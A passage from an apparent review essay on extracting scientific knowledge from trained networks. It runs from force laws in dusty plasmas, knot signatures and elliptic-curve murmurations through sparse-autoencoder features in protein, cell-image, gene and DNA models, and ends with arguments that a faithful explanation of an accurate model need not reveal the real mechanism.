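Physicists usually take a bead's charge to be proportional to its radius. Since mass grows with the cube of the radius, charge should grow as mass to the power 1/3, and a bead eight times as heavy should carry twice the charge. In the experiments, the power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, and at 0.80 the heavier bead would carry more than five times the charge. An earlier conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, reported a single power of 0.74 as a new scaling law. The later experiments suggest that the power rises with gas pressure, though they covered only three pressures.

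The screening length should depend only on the plasma, but it differed by almost a factor of three between a pair of small beads and a pair of large ones.

To check whether the method itself had produced these results, Yu and colleagues simulated beads that obeyed both assumptions. The method recovered the simulated charges and masses well, which makes the finding about charge fairly secure. But when the simulation included wakes, the method underestimated the screening length by 35%. The formula also fitted the real data with visible systematic errors, because it has no term for the wakes. The apparent effect of size on the screening length may therefore partly result from this omission, and the researchers advise interpreting it cautiously. They also cannot explain the charges. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are an obvious possible explanation, but they should make the power smaller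 than 1/3.

A later study from the same laboratory, *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives more evidence that the non-reciprocal forces matter. The researchers observed small, orderly clusters of beads that suddenly broke up and then formed again. Their simulations reproduced this behavior when the forces were non-reciprocal, but extra noise alone only made the beads jiggle more.

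### The signature of a knot

Sometimes researchers only need to know which variables matter and can work out the formula themselves. The best-known example is *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies et al., 2021), in which mathematicians worked with researchers at the AI company DeepMind.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if one can bend and stretch into the other without passing through itself. Mathematicians tell knots apart by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends or stretches. One invariant is the *signature*, a whole number calculated algebraically from a surface whose edge is the knot. For many knots, the space around the loop also has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, whose measurements, such as its volume, are invariants too. Nobody had connected this geometry with the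 signature.

Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of its geometric measurements, and it did much better than chance. They then calculated *attributions*, scores for how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each input. Three inputs stood out, and a network given only those three was nearly as accurate.

All three describe the *cusp*, the region next to the knot. Its boundary is shaped like the surface of a doughnut, which unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side of the parallelogram, λ, corresponds to a trip along the knot, and the other, μ, to a trip around it. If λ points along the horizontal axis, it takes one number to describe, while μ takes two. The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new invariant, the *natural slope*:

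slope = Re(λ/μ)

where Re means the real, or horizontal, part of a complex number. The slope was close to twice the signature. The team conjectured that the difference between them could never exceed a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant:

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Several large collections of knots supported this, but it was false. The team managed to construct knots that violated it by using a special kind of braid. They then brought in the *injectivity radius*, roughly half the length of the shortest loop in the space that cannot shrink to a point. It had also ranked fairly high in the attributions. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) proves that, for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

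|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Unlike the failed conjecture, the theorem allows a large difference when a knot's space contains a very short loop, because the right side of its inequality is then large.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that deep learning played a small role in this result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. The formula for the slope supports his argument. With λ horizontal, the slope equals λ × Re(μ)/|μ|², so it always has the same sign as Re(μ). A simple table of correlations between the signature and each measurement would very likely have drawn attention to Re(μ). Finding the whole ratio would have taken more work, but the mathematicians found it, not the network.

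Davis thinks deep learning contributed much more to the paper's other result, in a branch of algebra called representation theory, although he considers this use similar in kind to what experimental mathematicians have done for decades. In his view, the network mainly marked many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying, and did not guide anyone's intuition. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) is more favourable and argues that deep learning helps most with the intuitive side of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and guessing where counterexamples might be. The dispute is about how much the network contributed to the discovery, and doesn't affect the theorem's validity, which depends on its proof.

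### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Its *rank* measures how many independent infinite families of fractional solutions it has, and can be very hard to determine. Counting solutions in clock arithmetic is much easier. On a clock with five hours, where x and y run from 0 to 4, this equation has seven solutions. The *Frobenius trace* at a prime number p is p minus the number of solutions, so here it is 5 − 7 = −2. Every curve has a trace for nearly every prime.

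Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had considerable success training classifiers to predict a curve's rank from its traces. Together with Alexey Pozdnyakov, they then averaged the traces of many curves of the same rank at each prime. The averages rose and fell in waves as the primes grew. They called the pattern *murmurations* because the graphs looked like flocks of starlings, according to *Unveiling Arithmetic Statistics of Congruent Number Elliptic Curves* (2025). Nobody had expected the pattern, although mathematicians had studied these traces for decades.

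The classifiers led the mathematicians to the right data, but the pattern appeared in a plot of averages. Examining the classifiers more closely would probably not have revealed it. *Murmurations* (2026), a case study of the discovery, reports that attribution methods detect the waves, but the signal they pick up comes mostly from Mestre–Nagao sums, which are weighted sums of traces already known to be related to rank. An attribution ranks inputs by how much they help the prediction, so a familiar regularity that predicts well can hide a new one.

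Nina Zubrilina later proved an exact formula for the corresponding averages over modular forms, a wider class of objects closely related to elliptic curves. In 2025, Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland proposed a formula for elliptic curves ordered by the size of their coefficients. It agrees well with the data but remains a conjecture. The pattern also depends on which curves go into the average. *Unveiling Arithmetic Statistics of Congruent Number Elliptic Curves* found no clear murmurations in the special family it examined.

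### Which of these conditions language meets

All of these teams started with already defined quantities, usually only a few, such as masses, distances, volumes or traces. Their data contained little noise because it came from simulations, exact calculation or careful laboratory tracking. The physicists also knew that forces add up, so they could give each force its own part of the network. The mathematicians did not need to know a rule like this, because they looked for patterns in the inputs instead of replacing the inside of a network with formulas.

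Language meets the condition on data fairly well. Text contains errors and mixes dialects, but writers follow rules such as subject-verb agreement most of the time.

The number of variables is a bigger problem. A language model's input is a string of tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands, and linguists disagree about which properties of those tokens belong in a grammar. A transformer also has no separate parts for agreement and word meaning. The argument that a graph network's messages must be forces depends on knowing from physics that their sum should be a total force. A transformer similarly adds up the outputs of its attention heads, but no theory of grammar specifies what that sum should be, so the argument has no counterpart for language.

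A rule of grammar is also not usually a numerical formula. The linguistic equivalent of symbolic regression would mutate and recombine grammars, and score each by its length and its fit to the text. Ahuja and colleagues scored grammars this way, but they wrote the candidates themselves. An automatic search would have far more possible grammars to consider than the hundred million formulas in the solar-system study, and it would still need a list of categories to build the rules from.

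Some small questions about language do fit the pattern. A writer can use either "is" or "are" after "the committee", and linguists can list a handful of factors that might affect the choice. They could train a network on those factors and calculate attributions, as Davies and colleagues did for knots. But Davis's objection would then fully apply, because ordinary statistics can also handle a choice between two options that depends on a few known factors.

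## Finding features that have no name yet

Probes, interventions and symbolic regression all start from properties that somebody has named. To find a property that nobody has thought of, researchers have to divide a network's activations into parts and then work out what the parts mean.

The simplest way to find unnamed features is to examine one unit of the network at a time, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction. A layer with 320 units can hold only 320 directions at right angles to each other, but many more if they overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm as long as few of the directions are in use at once. Researchers still dispute how often superposition prevents them from interpreting a language model's units directly.

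### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the activations x at one token as a sum of a few *features*, which it picks from a large set that it has learned:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant list of numbers, d₁ is the direction of the first feature, and f₁ is that feature's strength at this token. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in x, but nearly all the strengths are zero. The autoencoder computes each strength with learned weights wᵢ and a learned constant cᵢ:

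fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

If x̂ is the sum that results, training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises differences between the sum and the original activations. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes the strengths of unneeded features to zero. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

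Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly either by giving the first feature a strength of 3 and the second a strength of 4, or by giving the third a strength of 5. The total strength is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours using the third feature alone.

Now suppose x is (4, 4). The third feature alone, at a strength of 5.6, gives (3.36, 4.48), with a squared error of 0.64. Combining the third feature at 5 with the first at 1 removes the error but raises the total strength to 6. The combination has the lower loss if λ is less than 1.6, and the third feature alone has the lower loss if λ is greater.

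Some researchers replace the second penalty with a simpler rule, *TopK*, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Either way, training produces a numbered list of unlabeled features. To find out what feature 3 responds to, somebody has to look at the inputs where it is strongest, compare them with what is already known, or change its strength and see how the model's predictions change.

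### Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained autoencoders on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, one of the best-known of these models. For each amino acid, an autoencoder turned a layer's 320 activations into 10,240 features.

They then compared the features with 433 concepts in Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled binding sites, structural regions and other parts of proteins. They scored each pair of feature and concept by

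F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that carry the label, and R is the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once. A score above 0.5 counted as a match. The definition of R is lenient. For example, one feature responds to just two positions in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. An ordinary count would have given it an R of 0.011, but it gets 1 because it finds those two positions in every such domain tested.

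| What Simon and Zou compared with Swiss-Prot | Matches in the best layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single units of ESM-2 | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Autoencoder features from ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

Some of the difference between the first two rows exists because there are 32 times as many features as units. In the best layer, about 14% of units and 25% of features had a match. The number of different concepts is better evidence that the autoencoder separated things that the units had mixed together.

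Across all layers, fewer than a fifth of the features matched anything in Swiss-Prot. An unmatched feature may be noise, or it may be a pattern that biologists know but have not entered in the database. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a major catalogue of short protein patterns contained only about 350 in 2025. Only some of the unmatched features, if any, would be new to biology.

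Simon and Zou asked the language model Claude to describe 1,200 features from examples of proteins that activated them. They tested each description by having Claude predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature, and the median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72. Descriptions of features without a good match in Swiss-Prot predicted activation about as well as the others. One of these features activated on a spiral-like fold that Claude could name even though Swiss-Prot does not label it. Claude also received the written database entries for each protein, which made it more likely to describe a feature in terms of existing knowledge.

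Features sometimes exposed gaps in the database. One feature responded to a single amino acid inside a pattern called the Nudix box. It was also strongly active in a protein that had no Nudix label, and a second database confirmed that this protein contains the pattern. Another feature suggested where a group of bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound. Nobody had labelled these sites, and Simon and Zou note that they still need validation.

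Experiments also showed that some features affect the model's predictions. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Strengthening a feature for this pattern at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening a feature for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where it was strengthened.

In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) worked with whole proteins as well as single amino acids. According to the MIT News article *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, a typical autoencoder expanded a representation of 480 numbers to about 20,000. Many of the features matched known protein families and functions, such as the detection of smells and tastes. Gujral told MIT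 News that biologists might one day learn something new from more powerful models. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) express the same hope in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*.

Laboratory measurements support some named features. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with experiments in which biologists mutated proteins and measured how well they worked. The more positions at which a mutation weakened a feature linked to a known function, the more function the protein had lost. The evidence for unnamed features is weaker. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that point to amino acids not previously known to help small antibodies withstand heat, but describes them only as candidates.

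### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Simon and Zou included the shuffled network because an autoencoder can find readable features even where there is nothing to discover. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised the same concern about the automatic scores that researchers use to judge features, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In a common scoring method, a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, much as Claude did for the proteins. If features from a random network score as well as those from a trained one, a good score is not evidence that the trained network has learned anything.

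A random network can produce such features because it passes on information about its input. Each occurrence of "cabinet" starts with the same list of numbers, and a layer of random weights does not erase that similarity. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "cabinet", which is easy to describe and predict. The same effect helped ELMo's random layer in the test on syntax trees.

The results for proteins partly answer the objection. The shuffled network yielded hundreds of features that each responded to a single kind of amino acid, but none that matched the more complex concepts in Swiss-Prot. The matches found in the trained ESM-2 therefore depended on what it had learned. Simon and Zou conclude that autoencoders pick up properties of both the model and its data.

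This reply works only for features that match a database. An unnamed feature has no match to count, so researchers must rely on other signs that it is meaningful, such as a good description or a consistent pattern of activity. A random network might produce these signs too. A feature that comes straight from the data could still interest a biologist, but if a random network yields the same feature, finding it did not require training a large model.

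### Images of cells

Text and proteins come with many labels, but even experts struggle to say what they are looking at in microscope images of cells. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained to fill in missing patches of these images. Some of the images show cells in which biologists had disabled a single gene, which often changes a cell's appearance in ways that people find hard to see or describe.

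A standard TopK autoencoder left 8,026 of its 8,192 features almost completely unused. Donhauser and colleagues replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search, which reduced the number of unused features to 341. The search chooses the five directions that best fit the activations, subtracts what they account for, and repeats this up to twenty times on the remainder. They also used images of untreated cells to scale down variation present in every experiment, such as the stages of cell division, so that the features would reflect the effects of disabling genes.

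A feature's score was how much more often it was active in images with a given label than in others. The autoencoder's best features scored almost as well as those from CellProfiler, a set of 964 measurements experts designed by hand. The two sets tended to do well on the same labels (correlation 0.71), which suggests that the autoencoder mostly rediscovered patterns like the ones the experts had chosen.

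One feature was strongest in images of cells that lacked genes for proteins that hold neighbouring cells together. Disabling a gene does not affect every cell in a dish, so the researchers examined which parts of each image matched the feature. An expert had judged 31 of the 124 cells in five images to be unaffected. The feature was weak over 27 of those 31 and strong around all the other 93. Neither the network nor the autoencoder had received labels showing which cells were affected.

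The expert's judgment confirms that the feature picks out a real difference between cells, but biologists already knew that cells without these proteins become round and isolated. Other features corresponded to dead cells or to light leaking into the microscope. The features also lost much of the information needed to recognise subtler changes in shape, which people most need help to see. Donhauser and colleagues suggest that unknown biological concepts could be discovered this way, but they don't claim to have discovered any.

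### Gene activity in single cells

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on tens of millions of measurements of how active each gene is in a single cell. Kendiukhov trained TopK autoencoders with k set to 32 on every layer of both models. This produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT, not counting features that were never active.

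Kendiukhov concludes from this that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70 to 1. But that total covers 18 layers, each with its own autoencoder and its own 1,152 dimensions. Each layer has four features per dimension, a ratio Kendiukhov chose before training. The number of features is therefore weak evidence of how many concepts the model has.

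To name a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes where it was strongest and tested whether any known group of genes contained more of them than expected by chance. The groups, such as the genes involved in copying DNA, came from five databases. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one group.

In Geneformer, 95% to 98.5% of the unmatched features in each layer tended to be active together with matched ones. This is weak evidence that the unmatched features mean something, and no experiment tested them. Each layer's features fell into only 6 to 12 clusters, which together contained at least 96% of all the features, so almost any feature would share a cluster with a matched one. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and takes the result to show only that most unmatched features are not random noise.

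The matched features did affect Geneformer's predictions. Kendiukhov switched off 50 of them one at a time, and for the median feature, the effect on genes in the matching group was 2.36 times the effect on all other genes. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so the features affected genes in the matching group about as much as other genes. However, the scGPT test used placeholder values for gene activity, which probably weakened the result.

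Biologists most want such models to show which genes control which others. *Transcription factors* are proteins that switch other genes on or off, and a database lists many of their known targets. Kendiukhov used measurements from cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time, including the genes for 48 transcription factors. Suppressing a gene nearly always changed some feature in Geneformer, but the changed features matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors. Training the autoencoder on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5.

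The list of known targets is incomplete, so the test may have missed some correct matches. Still, the model seems to have learned mainly which genes are often active together. Two genes can be active together because one controls the other, or because a third controls both, and a model can predict one from the other equally well in either case. Giving the features better names would not help a biologist choose between these explanations.

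### Bacteria arranged by descent

Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model's representations correspond to several known biological features. One is the *prophage*, a stretch of viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tests the prophage feature from Evo 2's autoencoder. The feature was active only in prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active where there was no prophage. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. A feature can therefore fit its label in the examples used to name it and be much less reliable elsewhere.

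Other patterns do not fit into single features. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the model arranges more than 2,400 species of bacteria by descent. Goodfire sampled random stretches of each species' DNA and averaged Evo 2's activations over them. The random sampling prevented two species from looking alike merely because the researchers had compared the same gene in both.

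Goodfire then searched for a transformation like the structural probe's, using distances between species on a published evolutionary tree instead of distances between words. With only ten dimensions, the correlation between the transformed distances and the tree distances was 0.98 for the species used in the search and about 0.9 for groups of related species left out.

The search for this arrangement depended on a tree that biologists had already drawn. Goodfire says that current autoencoders do not capture such patterns well, because the information lies in the distances between many points rather than in one direction. The model may also rely on clues that biologists already know. Related species have similar frequencies of short letter combinations in their genomes, and Goodfire could use the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters to predict a species' position in the ten dimensions,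 with a correlation of about 0.9.

The strength of the finding is also uncertain. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat the work in four and a half days with 2,458 species. The same kind of arrangement appeared, but the correlation was 0.504, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. Both figures are for species used in the search. The paper suggests that its species may have covered the tree less evenly, and Goodfire had not published the details needed to make the same selection.

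### Tracing a prediction to single letters of DNA

Researchers can also look for unknown patterns by starting from a model's predictions instead of its activations. One such method is PISA ("pairwise influence by sequence attribution"), which the Stowers Institute (2026) announced in August. Charles McAnany, Julia Zeitlinger and colleagues developed it for networks that take a stretch of DNA as input and predict an experimental measurement at every letter.

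Earlier attribution methods gave each letter a single score for its influence on the whole prediction, as Davies and colleagues did for each measurement of a knot. With a single score, a letter that raises the prediction by 2 in one place and lowers it by 2 in another appears to have no influence, because the effects cancel. PISA separately scores each letter's influence on the prediction at each position, which gives a two-dimensional map.

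The team applied it to measurements of *nucleosomes*, the spools of protein that DNA winds around. An enzyme cuts exposed DNA but leaves the DNA wound around the spools intact, so the surviving pieces show where the nucleosomes were. But the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others. The network had learned the enzyme's preferences along with the biology, since both helped it predict the data.

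The enzyme's preferences produced a distinctive pattern in the PISA maps, which showed that the network had learned this bias, a fault that its accuracy had not revealed. The researchers trained a separate model on the bias alone and subtracted its contribution, so that a second model learned only the biology.

Maps of the corrected model showed sequences that influence the position of nucleosomes hundreds of letters away. Many of these sequences affected nucleosomes on one side more than the other. The researchers investigated this asymmetry and found that such sequences mark the boundaries of *chromatin domains*, large folded regions of DNA that limit which genes a regulatory sequence can reach. Biologists normally map these boundaries with expensive three-dimensional methods. According to the institute, the team found thousands of them from nucleosome data alone, often more precisely than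 those methods do.

Earlier work had suggested a connection between nucleosomes and these boundaries, but had not identified the exact sequences. This makes PISA the clearest case so far of a model leading biologists to something they did not expect. The team also designed new DNA sequences to arrange nucleosomes in particular ways and tested some of them in the laboratory. The predictions held, which supports the rules for positioning nucleosomes. The announcement does not describe a similar test of the boundaries, such as changing a boundary sequence in a living cell to see whether the domain changes.

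### Teaching a concept without a word for it

The boundary sequences were easy to explain because biologists already had the concepts of a boundary and a sequence. A model might also use a concept that people have no words for. Researchers could identify it as a direction in the activations and confirm that it affects the output, but still be unable to explain what it is.

Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to use examples to get around this problem. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They looked for directions in its activations that separate the lines of play it chooses from those it rejects. They treated these directions as candidate concepts and filtered them in two ways.

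- A concept had to be *novel*. The researchers compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from games between people, and kept concepts that the first set could account for more easily than the second.
- It also had to be *teachable*. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind.

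In the final test, four leading grandmasters first tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally attempted new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Only four players took part, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles rather than from the concepts. The filter for teachability is still useful, because it rejects directions that even another network cannot learn from examples. The method is more limited for science than for chess, because players can benefit from a concept they cannot state, while scientists have to state a structure before they can test it on new cases.

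A language model can at least try to put a concept into words. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises work by John Hewitt, one of the inventors of the structural probe, with Oyvind Tafjord, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim. They add an invented word to a model's vocabulary and train it on examples of a concept. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect responses that share some property, such as being only one sentence long.
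2. Pair each one with a request that contains the new word, as in "Give me a ~concept answer".
3. Keep all of the model's weights fixed, and adjust only the list of numbers that represents the new word until the model gives responses of this kind.
4. Ask the model what the word means.

The researchers check the answer with a *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the new word in the request with the model's own definition and see whether the responses still have the property.

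When they did this for one-sentence answers, Google's Gemma 3 4B gave "lack" as a synonym. The researchers took this for a failure, but when they asked the model for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it listed the main ingredients in a few words. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse style. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model. The team calls such words *machine-only synonyms*.

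Longer definitions can be easier to understand. After training on incorrect answers, Gemma wrote that such answers show a complete lack of understanding of the question. That is roughly right, although nobody had described the property to the model. But in another attempt, it described the answers as truncated sentences or random characters, which is a different fault from being wrong.

The plug-in evaluation measures whether a definition has the right effect on a model. "Lack" passes, but it would mislead anyone who read it, so a definition meant for people must also be tested on people. The researchers also knew the properties in advance, because they had chosen the training examples. They have not yet shown that the method can explain a concept nobody had named.

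Linguists could study an unnamed feature from a language model's autoencoder by collecting the sentences in which it is strongest, training a new word on them and asking the model to define the word. If the definition described a grammatical pattern, they could write new sentences that fit the pattern and others that nearly do, then check whether the feature activates only on those that fit. They could also ask native speakers whether they treat the two kinds of sentence differently, which would be far quicker than the laboratory work needed for an unnamed protein feature.

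## Checking that the structure belongs to the domain

Suppose linguists extract a rule from a language model, and tests confirm that the model follows it. They have learned something about the model, but the rule may still be false of the language. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this remains possible no matter how accurate the model is or how exactly the explanation describes the model.

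### What accuracy and faithfulness leave open

Write f for the way a phenomenon turns inputs into outcomes, h for a network that predicts those outcomes, and g for an explanation of the network. Then

f ← h ← g

where each arrow means "approximates". Scientists compare the network's predictions with real outcomes to see whether h approximates f, which Oh and Jin call *reliability*. They compare the explanation with the network to see whether g approximates h, and an explanation that describes the network correctly is *faithful*. Neither comparison looks at how the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Together they therefore cannot show that the network works the way the phenomenon does.

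Oh and Jin begin with the failure of networks that DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Attribution maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers radiologists use to tell left from right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were faithful. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so any difference between the sources helped the networks predict the diagnosis. When tested at new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

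Other false clues may survive every such test. If sick patients lay in one position on the X-ray table and healthy patients in another, at every hospital anyone could check, a network that detects the position would make the same predictions as one that detects the disease. More X-rays of the same kind couldn't tell the two networks apart. An X-ray of a sick patient in the healthy patients' position could, but someone would have to arrange it. Researchers could alter an image to add signs of the disease while keeping the position fixed, or find a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. Either way, they would already need to know something about the domain.

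The gap remains even if a network is right about every possible input. Two programs could reproduce all the answers of a pupil who never makes a mistake in multiplication, one by repeated addition and the other by adding logarithms. Faithful explanations of the two programs would describe different methods, and at most one could be the pupil's. Someone who studied only the program that used the pupil's method would be right about the pupil only by luck, because the other program gives the same answers.

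The argument also applies to theories that people write by hand, as Ptolemy's epicycles show. How strong it is depends on what one hopes to discover. Oh and Jin are concerned with causes and mechanisms, but a regularity can be worth finding even if it is neither. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a standard example from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, we can use the same formula to calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, or the length from the height. The formula is true and useful in both directions, although only the height explains the shadow.

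Researchers can check a regularity of this weaker kind using only new cases. For example, they can test whether English verbs agree with the main noun by asking speakers about new sentences, whichever network suggested the rule. But Oh and Jin's argument applies in full to claims about mechanism, such as the claim that speakers find the main noun in the same way as the network.

### Many mechanisms for the same data

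In *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, McCormick (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from statistics and adds a way to tell which questions the data can answer. Scientists usually observe *proxies*, or traces of a cause, rather than the cause itself. Gregor Mendel, for instance, could see the shape and colour of his peas but not the hereditary factors behind them. Different mechanisms can produce the same proxies. A question about the mechanism is *identified* if every mechanism compatible with the observations and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. It is *partially identified* if those mechanisms imply different answers within a limited range.

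A small example shows the difference. Suppose two quantities, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every observation, and the outcome y is always twice their common value. At least three formulas fit perfectly:

| Formula | y when x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 5 | y when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2x₁ | 10 | 6 |
| y = 2x₂ | 10 | 2 |
| y = x₁ + x₂ | 10 | 4 |

All three agree when the inputs are equal, so these observations can answer that question. The three disagree as soon as someone changes only one input.

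The equation y = ax₁ + (2 − a)x₂ fits the data for any value of a. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, it gives y = 2 + 2a. If we assume that y has this form and that raising either input never lowers it, then a must lie between 0 and 2, so y must lie between 2 and 6. The answer is partially identified. More observations with equal inputs would not narrow this range, but a single precise observation with unequal inputs would. For example, observing y = 4 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 would mean that a = 1.

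Ahuja and colleagues deliberately trained their transformers on text that fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its main noun and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. Ordinary English distinguishes the two rules because it contains sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nouns differ in number and only the main-noun rule gives "are".

Looking for the simplest rule doesn't remove the problem. The formulas 2x₁ and 2x₂ are equally short, so length gives no reason to prefer either. McCormick regards a preference for simplicity as another assumption that researchers should state, along with the alternatives it excludes. A short rule is less likely to fit by chance than a long one, which is a good reason to test it first. But if a longer rule predicts the same observations, researchers can't conclude from those observations that the short one is true.

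McCormick also proves that if two mechanisms produce the same data but call for different answers, A and B, any procedure that always gives a single answer will be wrong with probability at least one half for one of them. Because the procedure receives the same data in both cases, it answers A with the same probability, p, in both. It is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p when the right answer is A, and at least p when the right answer is B. Since 1 − p and p add up to 1, one of them must be at least one half.

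Language models make this limit easy to forget because they readily turn rival explanations into one fluent story. McCormick calls this *narrative collapse*. It is a risk whenever researchers ask a language model to explain a pattern, as Binz and colleagues did with the product ratings, where one formula fitted two different explanations.

### Peas, bad air and new kinds of data

Mendel's peas show how the right observations can distinguish between rival mechanisms. He crossed plants from a round, yellow line with plants from a wrinkled, green one, then crossed the offspring with each other. In the next generation, round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green peas appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. To explain this, Mendel proposed that each plant inherits factors for shape and colour independently. McCormick compares his explanation with a deliberately crude alternative in which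 two weighted coin flips determine each pea's shape and colour, each giving the dominant form with probability ¾. The coins produce round-yellow peas with probability ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, and the other three proportions also match.

The two accounts make different predictions for a *testcross*, in which a breeder crosses one of the round-yellow hybrids with a wrinkled-green plant. Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1. Counting more peas from the original cross could not have distinguished the two accounts.

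McCormick also simulated the effect on neural networks. Sixty small networks learned to predict the offspring of simulated crosses between round-yellow hybrids, and were then tested on a cross between a round-yellow and a wrinkled-green plant. Another sixty trained on data that also included testcrosses and two other kinds of cross, with each kind labelled. McCormick measured each network's distance from the average prediction by adding up the differences across its four probabilities. Among the networks that predicted held-out data almost equally well, the mean distance was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second.

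The improvement is unsurprising, since the training data for the second set of networks included testcrosses. Networks that make the same predictions can also still be wrong. The simulation is more useful as a warning that networks with nearly the same test scores can make different predictions for a new cross, as those in the first set did.

The history of medicine has a more harmful example. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed epidemics on bad air had strong evidence, since disease was common near sewers and stagnant water, and cleaning up these places often improved health. Germ theory fitted the same facts. It gained support when researchers found evidence that distinguished the two theories, such as comparisons of households with different water sources during cholera outbreaks, and experiments with microbes grown in the laboratory.

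### What can come out of a model

When rival mechanisms produce the same data, scientists can still use a model to answer questions about the data themselves, because the answers are the same under every mechanism. For example, a network that predicts British newspaper text well can be used to estimate how often "are" follows "the committee", even if nobody knows what goes on in a writer's mind. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is about analysing models in this way to learn about real phenomena. The estimates are trustworthy only where the training data are plentiful. Far from the data, two equally accurate networks may make different predictions, as McCormick's did for the testcross.

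Researchers have to add assumptions to learn about mechanisms, and they can build these assumptions into the network. Posner and colleagues recommend something like this. They point out that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and argue that training itself must encourage a network to organise what it learns into reusable mechanisms. Oh and Jin anticipate such proposals and object that if engineers allow only networks that share the phenomenon's organisation, that organisation came from the engineers, not the network.

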